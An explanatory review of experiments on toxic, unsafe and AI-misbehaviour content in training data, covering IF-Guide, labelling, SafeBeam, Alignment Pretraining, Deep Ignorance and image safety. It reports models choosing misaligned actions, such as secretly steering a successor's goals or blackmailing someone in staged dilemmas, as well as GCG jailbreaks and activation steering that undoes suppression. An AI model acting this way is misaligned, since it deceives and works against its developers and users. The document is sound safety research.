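The best evidence against letting models learn from toxic text comes from *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which left the toxic words in the corpus but trained the model to give them a lower probability. If an insult has a probability of 20% at some point in a document, ordinary training raises that probability, while this method lowers it.

The method first has to find the tokens that make a model toxic. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training data counted for slightly more. Each token *t* in the corpus gets a score:

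score(*t*) = −(*g*toxic − *g*clean)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*t*)

Here *g*toxic is the average change to the model's parameters that would most quickly make a set of toxic continuations more likely, and *g*clean is the same for clean continuations. Subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of ordinary words that appear in both sets. ∇*L*(*t*) is how the loss on the token changes with the parameters, and *H* corrects for the curvature of the loss. A high score means that learning to predict the token would make the model more likely to write toxic text.

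Coalson and colleagues treated tokens in the top 1% of scores as toxic, along with the tokens next to them. They worked through the documents with the most high-scoring tokens first and stopped when they had selected 2% of the corpus. They then pretrained a new model with a modified loss:

loss = −Σ log *p*(ordinary tokens) + *λ* × Σ log *p*(selected tokens)

The first part is the usual loss. The second part penalises the model for predicting the selected tokens, with a strength *λ* that the researchers set to 1.

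Scoring tokens takes a lot of computation. Scoring a billion tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip took 145 hours with a one-billion-parameter model, but only 7.5 hours with a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts. The smaller model chose tokens about as well.

The researchers pretrained four models of up to about a billion parameters on four passes through a billion tokens of web text. They compared IF-Guide with a toxicity filter that replaced the documents it removed with clean ones, so the corpus didn't shrink. They also tried DPO with preferences against toxic text, and RAD, which uses a second model to steer the first away from toxic tokens as it generates text. The table shows their results for Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. The toxicity columns give the share of RealToxicityPrompts openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

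| Treatment | Harmless openings | Toxic openings | Perplexity | Accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 84.8% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Toxicity filter | 20.1% | 51.3% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 69.2% | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 2.2% | 25.4% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 2.9% | 10.1% | 22.22 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and DPO | 2.0% | 7.6% | 22.59 | 45.8% |

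IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than filtering did, but unlike filtering, it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 18.74 to 22.22, an increase of 0.17 in the loss. It rose more for Llama-3.2-1B, from 17.83 to 23.01. Coalson and colleagues expect the damage to shrink with more training data, but they haven't tested that. On harmless openings, RAD did slightly better than IF-Guide without lowering accuracy, but it requires running a second model whenever the first generates text.

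These results fit poorly with the idea that a model needs to learn toxic text before developers can control it. DPO cut Pythia-1B's overall toxicity rate by about a quarter both without IF-Guide (from 59.1% to 43.3%) and with it (from 6.5% to 4.8%). With Llama-3.2-1B, however, DPO made the ordinary model less toxic but the IF-Guide model slightly more toxic.

IF-Guide doesn't refute Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment, because neither team tried the other's treatment. It also doesn't support a safe-only corpus, because the method needs toxic text to penalise during training. The IF-Guide researchers used Detoxify, an open classifier, to filter toxic text, to pick the toxic examples that guided IF-Guide, and to grade the results. When they regraded Pythia-1B's output with a classifier trained to detect veiled hatred, 23.0% of openings led to a toxic continuation with IF-Guide, 41.0% with the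 filter and 56.3% with no treatment. The ranking held, but the gaps were smaller.

The penalty also works after pretraining. Coalson and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning models that had been pretrained on toxic text without it, including a 12-billion-parameter model pretrained on the Pile. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8, similar to the effect in pretraining, while perplexity rose by at most 6.5%. For the largest models, this took about 0.13% of the compute used for pretraining. This suggests that toxic behavior learned in pretraining is less permanent than Gehman and colleagues feared, at least as long as nobody trains the model further.

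### Does the treated model still know how to be toxic?

Coalson and colleagues also tested resistance to attack. They took 100 openings with highly toxic continuations and used GCG, the automated attack that Li and colleagues used, to search for added text that would make a model produce each continuation. The attack succeeded 39% to 43% of the time on the ordinary Pythia-410M model and the DPO-treated one, but only 22% of the time on the IF-Guide model. Even the gap between 22% and 39% would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. This is stronger evidence of resistance than the 4chan experiment produced for its model, although it too comes from a single training run for each model and measures abusive language, not help with dangerous tasks.

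In their introduction, the researchers attribute the difference to a lack of toxic directions in their models' activations. One of their tests seems to support this. They chose 426 prompts for which the ordinary Pythia-1B model predicted a toxic next word, then read off each layer's predictions in each model. In the ordinary model, the toxic words began to gain probability around the tenth of its 16 layers and ended with an average of 16%. DPO changed only the last three layers and lowered this final average to 13%. In the IF-Guide model, the average did not exceed 0.4% at any layer.

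Another of their tests suggests the opposite. They found the direction that separates toxic from non-toxic openings in each model's last layer, then pushed the activations along it while the model wrote. Pushing towards the toxic side made the ordinary model's writing more toxic. It had no effect on the IF-Guide model, but pushing the opposite way made that model produce toxic text for every opening. Coalson and colleagues conclude that the IF-Guide model had learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. The model could therefore still tell toxic openings from harmless ones, and anyone with a copy of it could reverse the suppression to make it write toxic text.

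## Do labels and timing change what a model learns from harmful text?

A developer can also keep harmful text in the corpus and mark it as harmful, so that the model learns both what the text contains and that it is unwanted. If a "bad" marker precedes every insult in the training data and a "good" marker precedes everything else, the model learns a separate distribution of text for each marker. An ordinary model learns only the mixture of the two:

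*p*(text) = *p*(good) × *p*(text | good) + *p*(bad) × *p*(text | bad)

Suppose 4% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic. A model that imitated the corpus perfectly would write about 4 toxic sentences in 100. If each sentence were labelled with a good or bad marker, a model that learned perfectly would write no toxic sentences after the good marker and only toxic sentences after the bad one. Anyone who can use the markers could therefore easily produce abuse.

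### Good and bad markers

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, the toxicity classifier that Coalson and colleagues later used for IF-Guide, and put a good or bad marker in front of it. A sentence apparently counted as good only if Detoxify gave it less than about a 0.06% chance of being toxic, so many of the "bad" sentences were probably harmless.

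When generating text, the researchers started with the good marker and blocked the model from writing either marker. The labelled model's average toxicity score was 0.0011 over 4,096 samples written without a prompt, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Writing without a prompt is an easy test. For a harder one, the researchers had an OpenAI model write prompts likely to draw out offensive text, building on the most successful prompts for ten rounds. The labelled model remained far less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising at the end.

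Filtering came second to labelling in the test without prompts. The filtered model was also less accurate than the ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage, while the labelled model was slightly more accurate. A penalty on toxic sentences, similar to the one in IF-Guide, gave the best protection against the hostile prompts but greatly reduced accuracy.

Korbak and colleagues also tested adding markers partway through training, after ordinary models had completed 50% or 90% of it. Neither version matched the model trained with markers throughout. The paper gives exact scores for a parallel experiment on leaks of personal information, where lower is again better: 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth.

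Part of that gap may come from the switch itself, because introducing two new markers made a partly trained model worse for about 100 million tokens, roughly a third of the shorter run. But even that run devoted 10% of all training to labelled text, far more than developers usually spend on fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that undesirable text should stay in the corpus and that developers should teach the model their preferences from the start. Their results support this for toxicity, though only in very small models.

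### Labels in plain words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used larger models and wrote their labels as ordinary text. They split the corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective. Samples scoring 0.5 or more could receive a toxic label, those below 0.1 could receive a non-toxic label, and those in between received none. The label is a number in the format they call MEDA and a short description or instruction in INST.

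The table shows how one invented passage would look in each format, and in the one that Maini and colleagues later used.

| Format | The passage as the model reads it |
|---|---|
| No label | The match starts at eight. Only an idiot would support the visitors. |
| Good and bad markers | *(good marker)* The match starts at eight. *(bad marker)* Only an idiot would support the visitors. |
| MEDA | toxicity: 0.5 The match starts at eight. Only an idiot would support the visitors. |
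| INST | This is a toxic post. Post: The match starts at eight. Only an idiot would support the visitors. |
| Warning marker | The match starts at eight. Only an idiot would *(warning marker)* support the visitors. |

MEDA gave every labelled toxic sample a score of 0.5, even if Perspective had scored it 0.8, and every labelled non-toxic sample a score of 0.1. The researchers left some samples in each group unlabelled so that the models would also learn from ordinary text. With INST, about 65% of the corpus had no label.

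In the test, the models continued the RealToxicityPrompts openings, with and without a non-toxic label in front. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Pretraining data | 1.3 billion parameters, no label in prompt | 1.3 billion, non-toxic label in prompt | 8.3 billion, no label in prompt | 8.3 billion, non-toxic label in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
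| Ordinary | 37% | not tested | 35% | not tested |
| Filtered | 31% | not tested | 28% | not tested |
| MEDA | 34% | 16% | not trained | not trained |
| INST | 34% | 14% | 30% | 11% |

Across the four main set-ups, which used models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, INST cut this share by an average of 61% when the prompt included the label. Without the label, MEDA and INST cut it by 5% to 13%, while filtering cut it by 16% to 19%. Labelling the corpus therefore has little effect on a model's default behaviour. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the label to every prompt, but anyone who downloads the model can leave it out or, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge, use the toxic label to get toxic text.

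The experiment lacks an important control, because the researchers never put the non-toxic label in front of prompts to the ordinary or filtered models. In Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment, an instruction to be respectful reduced toxicity even though no training text carried a label. Some of INST's advantage could likewise come from the plain meaning of its wording. The wording probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, since "toxicity: 0.1" is a much less natural instruction and worked almost as well.

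It is also unclear how much the labelled toxic text contributed. In one variation, the researchers labelled 11% of the non-toxic samples instead of 90%, and labelled as many toxic samples as before. The reduction in toxicity shrank from 60% to 27% for the 357-million-parameter model with the longer training run, and from 64% to 51% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training on labelled non-toxic text clearly matters, and perhaps a model could get most of the benefit from it with no toxic text in the corpus, but the paper reports no run that tests this.

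The labels were also meant to help the models recognise abuse, but the evidence that they did is weak. On four tests of detecting offensive or biased posts, the models with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer averaged between 49 and 58, and guessing scores 50. The 8.3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7 with ordinary data, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with INST. Filtering did about as well as labelling here, perhaps because the researchers replaced the samples they removed with non-toxic ones.

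The classifier's mistakes also affect the labels. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless passage in African-American English as toxic, a filter deletes the passage, while INST keeps it and labels it toxic. The model can still learn the dialect, but may avoid using it when prompted for non-toxic text. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that Perspective's bias could affect their method, but didn't measure the effect.

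Some developers already label pretraining text for a different reason. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes prefixing each example with its content type, language, domain and source to make learning more efficient. Adding a toxicity label to such a system would be simple once a classifier had scored the corpus.

However, the labels that make training most efficient may not be the best for controlling toxicity. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that web addresses or detailed quality scores let a model match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Coarse labels worked better for reducing toxicity. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced MEDA's two values with exact Perspective scores, the reduction in toxicity fell from 36% to 7%. Exact scores spread the training examples over many labels, which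 may leave too few examples per label for the model to learn what each one means.

### A warning marker and a safer search

Maini and colleagues put their marker inside the harmful text. They inserted it at random positions, equal in number to 5% of the passage's tokens, and never used it in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. The model learns to expect the marker whenever a passage looks unsafe, so the probability it gives to the marker works as a built-in warning. If the model has learned the pattern well, then roughly:

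*p*(marker comes next) ≈ 0.05 × *p*(passage is unsafe)

SafeBeam uses this warning while the model generates text. It modifies beam search, which develops several possible answers in parallel. At each step, ordinary beam search extends every partial answer with a few likely tokens and keeps the extended answers with the highest overall probability. SafeBeam first discards the half of the extended answers that the marker is most likely to follow, then keeps the most probable answers from the other half.

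Suppose a model is continuing "The new manager is" and keeps two partial answers at a time. It has "a complete" (probability 0.20) and "a very" (probability 0.10), and it tries three next words for each. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Probability | Chance that the marker comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a complete idiot | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 4.5% | discarded as risky |
| a very stupid | 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 | 4.0% | discarded as risky |
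| a complete beginner | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.030 | 0.3% | kept |
| a very kind | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.1% | kept |
| a very odd | 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 | 0.9% | discarded as risky |
| a complete mystery | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.2% | dropped as less probable |

Ordinary beam search would have kept the two insults, but SafeBeam keeps "a complete beginner" and "a very kind". By the formula above, a 4.5% chance of the marker corresponds to an estimated probability of about 90% that the passage is unsafe. For "a very odd" that probability is only 18%, but SafeBeam still discards it because it always removes half the candidates. If all six had been harmful, three would therefore have passed the check. SafeBeam also takes more computation than ordinary beam search, because it needs the model's prediction after every candidate, not just those it keeps.

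Maini and colleagues argue that the marker has to be part of pretraining. In their experiment, after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate was about 8% when the marker had been introduced in pretraining and about 30% when it was first introduced during instruction tuning.

This comparison doesn't isolate the timing of the marker. The model with the 8% rate had also trained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons, which had already roughly halved the rate without any marker. The paper says the other model had standard pretraining, so it apparently saw none of this material. A fairer comparison would train both models on this material and change only the timing of the marker.

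The safety reflections of Li, Tang and colleagues are a related kind of label. Their model writes its verdict as part of the text, whereas SafeBeam uses a probability that never appears in the answer.

### When should the safety material start?

Sam and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Maini's, studied timing more directly. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Each model trained only on safe text until the researchers added safety material, which they did after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never (labeled 100%). In one set of runs, this material was rewritten harmful text and refusals. In another, it also included harmful text with warning markers.

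They tested the models straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further training on school mathematics. For ordinary decoding, the model picked each token at random from its ten most likely choices, weighted by probability. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
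| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Under the automated attack GCG | little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The differences between starting points were clearest after the mathematics training, as in Maini and colleagues' work.

Sam and colleagues offer two hypotheses about timing, neither of which they tested. The first is that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before training on the safety material. If the material comes too early, the model might learn shallow rules that later training easily removes. The second is that SafeBeam may benefit from an early start, because it depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful text, and starting early gives the model more practice at making that link.

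The result under attack doesn't fit the second idea very well. GCG searched for extra text that would make each model begin its answer with "Sure". With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this much better than the one that started at 0%, even though that model had the most training with the marker. The search also wasn't set up to keep the marker's probability low. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could look for text that did both, and the experiment doesn't show how well any of the models would resist that.

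Training on the safety material from the beginning made harmful text slightly easier to detect inside the model. The researchers trained linear probes on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web passages and scored each probe by how often it ranked a random unsafe passage above a random safe one. Probes scored highest on models that had seen the safety material from the start, especially when it included warning markers. Scores in the middle layer ranged from roughly 0.66 to 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5, and scores in the last layer were only somewhat higher.

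Starting at 0% gave the cleanest separation between safe and harmful text in probes, but under ordinary decoding, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave safer answers. Better internal detection seems to help most when the decoding method uses it, as SafeBeam does.

The safety material hardly changed the models' general ability. Introducing it earlier made them slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, introducing it earlier made them refuse slightly more harmless requests, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

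These experiments vary the amount of safety material as well as its timing. A model that started on the new mixture at 0% of training trained on it for all 600 billion tokens, while models that started at 20% and 60% trained on it for 480 billion and 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more material didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't explain everything. A cleaner design would give each model the same amount of material and change only when it appeared. It would also include a model that received the material early and then returned to ordinary text, because in the existing runs the material continued to the end of training.

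Chance may also explain some of the pattern. The error bars on attack success come from sampling five sets of answers from the same model, and the researchers seem to have pretrained each model only once. Repeating a run would take about 5,000 chip-hours (32 Nvidia H100 chips for six or seven days). The evidence that some safety material is better than none is stronger than the evidence for choosing between 20% and 60%.

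### Labelled exposure and raw exposure

Sam and colleagues didn't train any model on harmful text without labels, rewriting or commentary, so the poor result for safe-only training doesn't show that models need to see toxic text in its original form. Their safe-only model saw neither the harmful subject matter nor the explanations and refusals that the other models received, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. In the runs without warning markers, the other models learned about harmful subjects mainly from rewritten pages and refusals, so their advantage can't be credited to the original wording.

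Korbak and colleagues provide the closest comparison between raw and labelled exposure, because they used the same corpus for both. The model trained on the raw text was the most toxic. Adding labels late reduced its toxicity, but not to the level of the model that had seen labels from the start. They didn't apply the late labels to a filtered model, so the experiment can't show whether toxicity is easier or harder to remove after raw exposure than after filtering.

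Li and colleagues' 4chan study is the best evidence in favour of training on unlabelled toxic text. However, it mainly measured toxic language, and its models had never learned to refuse. Sam and colleagues therefore overstate the finding when they cite it as showing that a model trained without harmful text can become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The distinctive style of 4chan posts may have worked as a label, though. If so, developers should have less control when the same amount of abuse is scattered through ordinary pages, and labelling that abuse should restore much of the control. Researchers could test this by pretraining three models on the same toxic passages in raw, labelled and rewritten form respectively, and a fourth without them, then giving all four the same preference training.

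## Does the answer carry over to other kinds of harmful content?

The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked well, although filtering harmful material other than toxic language should also backfire if a model has to learn about harm in order to avoid it. The researchers tentatively attribute the filter's success to the difference between knowledge and tendencies. A filter can remove precise technical facts because they appear in only a small share of documents, but a model can still assemble an insult from ordinary words.

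If this explanation is right, filtering should work best on facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training data, and less well on ways of speaking or acting. Researchers have since run experiments on text about misbehaving AI and on unsafe images, two cases that the explanation wasn't designed to fit.

### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being shut down. A model trained on them might imitate that behavior when it acts as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

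The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered web text. For another, they removed every document that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or that mentioned an intelligent machine alongside a word such as "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, including a news report on a university's public discussion of military AI. They trained other models on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of extra documents written by language models. These were news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction describing AIs that behaved either badly or well in difficult situations.

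The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The "misaligned" action is the one that goes against what the developers want. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to new situations. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

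| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model | After SFT and DPO | Held-back questions, base model | Held-back questions, after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Extra misbehaving AI throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 |
| Extra misbehaving AI in midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 59.8 | 37.9 |
| Extra misbehaving AI in a final billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 67.9 | 39.0 |
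| Extra well-behaved AI throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

Among the base models, filtering helped, but adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, much like the refusals and moral lessons that Maini and colleagues added to their corpus. Combining the documents with filtering lowered the base model's rate further, to 4.2%. After post-training, however, the combination scored 15.6%, slightly worse than the 13.2% for the documents alone. Models trained on the added documents also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

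SFT and DPO changed how the models ranked on misalignment. They barely affected the filtered model, but almost halved the misalignment rate of the model trained throughout on extra text about misbehaving AI. That model ended up less misaligned than both the unfiltered and the filtered ones. Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan, where toxic text made base models worse but easier to correct.

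Another comparison in the table supports the link more strongly. Two of the models were trained on the same extra text about misbehaving AI during midtraining, about half a billion tokens. One had also been trained on 5 billion tokens of such text earlier, and after post-training it chose the misaligned option less often, 26.9% of the time compared with 44.6% for the other.

That striking result depends on a single training run that went oddly. The model's misalignment rate dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of text about misbehaving AI had not changed, and the researchers could not explain why. They trained each model only once, because a run takes about 20,000 chip-hours, and their error bars reflect only variation in how the questions were worded and ordered.

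The two-option format also complicates the results. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The order of the options influenced the unfiltered model the most, both before and after post-training, which pulls its score towards 50%. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore be a weakness at multiple-choice questions, which could explain part of the 8-point gap between it and the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI. Choosing between two letters is also very different from deceiving someone, and these models weren't capable enough for realistic tests.

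Whatever the cause, timing mattered a great deal. When the researchers added text about misbehaving AI only in midtraining or in a final billion tokens, the models remained about 10 points more misaligned than the unfiltered one after the same SFT and DPO. Late exposure did lasting harm with a tenth of the material, so the study does not support adding such text in general. Timing mattered less for examples of good AI behavior. Adding them only in the final billion tokens led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout.

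In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models on documents about the company's principles for Claude. Adding fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut misbehaviour in staged dilemmas by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of such documents and stories, the rate at which a model blackmailed someone fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

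In Tice and colleagues' experiments, stories about virtuous AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than the mix of documents. The mix was closer to the test questions and had fewer words about plot and scenery, and either difference could explain the result.

Tice and colleagues also trained their finished models further. Misalignment rates stayed roughly the same after training on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. But training on bad advice in one narrow area, either medicine, money or extreme sports, made all the models they tried misbehave in unrelated conversations, and no pretraining corpus consistently protected against this. For example, after training on risky financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would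 do as ruler of the world.

### Dangerous technical knowledge

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was deliberately broad. It searched for terms common in specialist writing on biological threats, and in its strictest form it removed every document containing at least two of them. These made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents and included some ordinary science. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on either the original or the filtered text, using 550 billion tokens for each.

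The test used multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer on its own. Filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects. By this measure, filtering worked as intended, and there was no sign that ignorance made the models more dangerous.

More impressively, the filtered models still substantially resisted learning the missing subjects after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about them. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail after a few hundred steps, because the knowledge is still in the model. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguard used for comparison.

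Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the tokens used to pretrain the models, and anyone able to run a short fine-tuning job could probably run a longer one. The researchers expect obtaining suitable text to be harder. They also didn't train their models to follow instructions, so the experiment tests the models' knowledge but provides little evidence of how a finished assistant would behave.

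Filtering gives little protection when someone supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a relevant passage but not without it. Given the passages, the filtered models did well. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's activations when it processes text on the forbidden subjects, prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the passages were combined with fine-tuning.

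This limits what filtering can do for an assistant that searches the web, although a person who can already find the right passage gains less from the model's help. A company that keeps control of its model could use this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database on the sensitive subject. Anthropic has also studied controlling access by keeping such knowledge in separate parts of the model that can be switched on or off.

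Rathi and Radford tested a more precise filter, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a small classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, then tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. In the first, the model could still read those tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

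The second method worked better than removing whole documents, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, ordinary training could have matched the second method's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, and matched the loss from removing whole documents with about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

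Like the *Deep Ignorance* team, Rathi and Radford measured how easily someone could teach the missing subject again. They compared filtering with an "unlearning" method, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. The largest model with placeholders needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as the unlearned one to match the unfiltered model on medical text, while a model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, so filtering's protection may weaken as models grow, though more slowly than unlearning's.

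Of the token-filtered models, only the one with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model. It refused them twice as often, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Refusal training worked poorly on the document-filtered model, which refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So filtering out a subject can make refusal training easier or harder, depending on how the developer filters it.

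Rathi and Radford think the model with placeholders learned to refuse so well because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxic language, since most insults consist of words that also appear often in other contexts. Another of their tests supports this explanation. Linear probes could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in filtered models they did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. Filtering out a subject therefore left the models able to recognise it but less able to make distinctions within it. Judging whether a remark is an insult, a joke or a quotation requires similarly fine distinctions.

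### Unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a similar experiment on models that generate images from written descriptions. They pretrained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 8 million images each, changing only the share that a classifier had judged unsafe, for instance for showing nudity, violence, weapons or self-harm. They then generated 10,000 images with each model. Nine tenths of the prompts were adversarial, meaning they invited an unsafe image.

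| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

A larger share of unsafe images in the training data led to more unsafe output, but only when the prompts invited it. The effect was steepest at the low end. Raising the share from zero to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, about as much as raising it from 1.2% to 5%, and the last increase added only 1 point.

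These results are better supported than most in this field. A repeat with a different random seed came within 0.4 points at three of the four levels, and three other classifiers also found the least unsafe output from the model trained on no unsafe images. A model three times as large gave nearly the same results. To test whether the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of 1 million instead of 8 million. Unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the share mattered more in this experiment.

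Training on unsafe images raised the share of unsafe images the model produced by about 4 percentage points, from 16.6% with none in the training data to 20.6% with 1.2%. Friedrich and colleagues overstate this effect when they describe the 20.6% as a 17-fold amplification of the 1.2%.

The unsafe output at 0% is harder to explain. The most likely explanation is that the model combines harmless elements into unsafe pictures. For example, it can learn what people, ropes and frightened faces look like from separate photographs and put them together on request. Unsafe training images that the classifier missed don't fully explain the result, because the rate fell only to 13.6% when the researchers kept only images that four classifiers all judged safe. The result also doesn't seem to be peculiar to their AI-generated training images, since the rate rose to 23.1% with 1.5 million real images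 that the original classifier had judged safe.

Further training on safe images then increased unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, which was still the lowest rate, while the models trained on unsafe images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. They suspect that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, and so better at drawing unsafe pictures.

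Toxic text seemed to make Li and colleagues' language models easier to correct. The closest test here of whether unsafe training images do the same for an image model changed the component that turns the written prompt into numbers. Replacing the standard version with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered unsafe output from 14.7% to 9.6% for the model trained on no unsafe images, and from 18.5% to 13.0% for the one trained on 1.2% unsafe images. Both improved by about the same number of percentage points, and the filtered model still produced less unsafe output. But the researchers made this change before pretraining, so the test doesn't show which finished model would be easier to correct.

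### Can the model rebuild what the filter removed?

The image experiment also lets us compare different kinds of harm within the same models. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose closely with the share of unsafe training images (a rank correlation of 0.96 for each), but hateful images and self-harm showed no significant link. Friedrich and colleagues point out that drawing nudity takes specific visual knowledge, while whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. Although nudity isn't a fact in the usual sense, a model would struggle to work out what it looks like from pictures of clothed people. A scene of humiliation needs only ordinary people in a certain arrangement. The explanation predicts this pattern, and differences between studies can't account for it.

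Weapons are an exception. Images of weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the 1.2% corpus, but they accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points by which that corpus raised unsafe output. A gun is just as concrete as a naked body, so removing pictures of guns should have helped more. Perhaps the filtered corpus still contained enough harmless pictures of weapons, such as those in museums or films, for the model to learn what they look like.

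If so, what remains in the corpus matters most, whether or not the harm involves a fact. In MedSafetyWorld, models worked out harmful facts from harmless ones that the filter had kept, which supports the same conclusion. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* may have succeeded partly because it was so broad. It removed a twelfth of all documents, including much of the science surrounding the dangerous material. A filter aimed only at the most dangerous statements might have left enough behind for a model to reconstruct them. An equally broad filter for toxic language would remove most descriptions of anger, contempt and cruelty, along with much of literature and history.

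The experiment on misbehaving AI fits the explanation less neatly. The filtered base model still chose the misaligned option on 31% of questions, perhaps because ordinary text contains plenty of people who lie and cling to power. But on held-out questions, filtering cut the base model's rate from 39.6% to 21.7%, a large reduction for what is supposed to be a tendency. Toxicity filters have similarly halved how often base models write abuse. So filtering does weaken tendencies, at least before post-training, and the difference from knowledge is one of degree. The explanation also doesn't account for why extra text about misbehaving AI leads to better behaviour after post-training when it comes early and worse behaviour when it comes late.

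The contrast is clearer in how easily someone can bring the harm back. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted further training on hundreds of millions of tokens about the subjects missing from their pretraining data, because they had to learn each fact from scratch. Tice and colleagues' models became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a single field, even though the advice was unrelated to the questions that revealed the misalignment.

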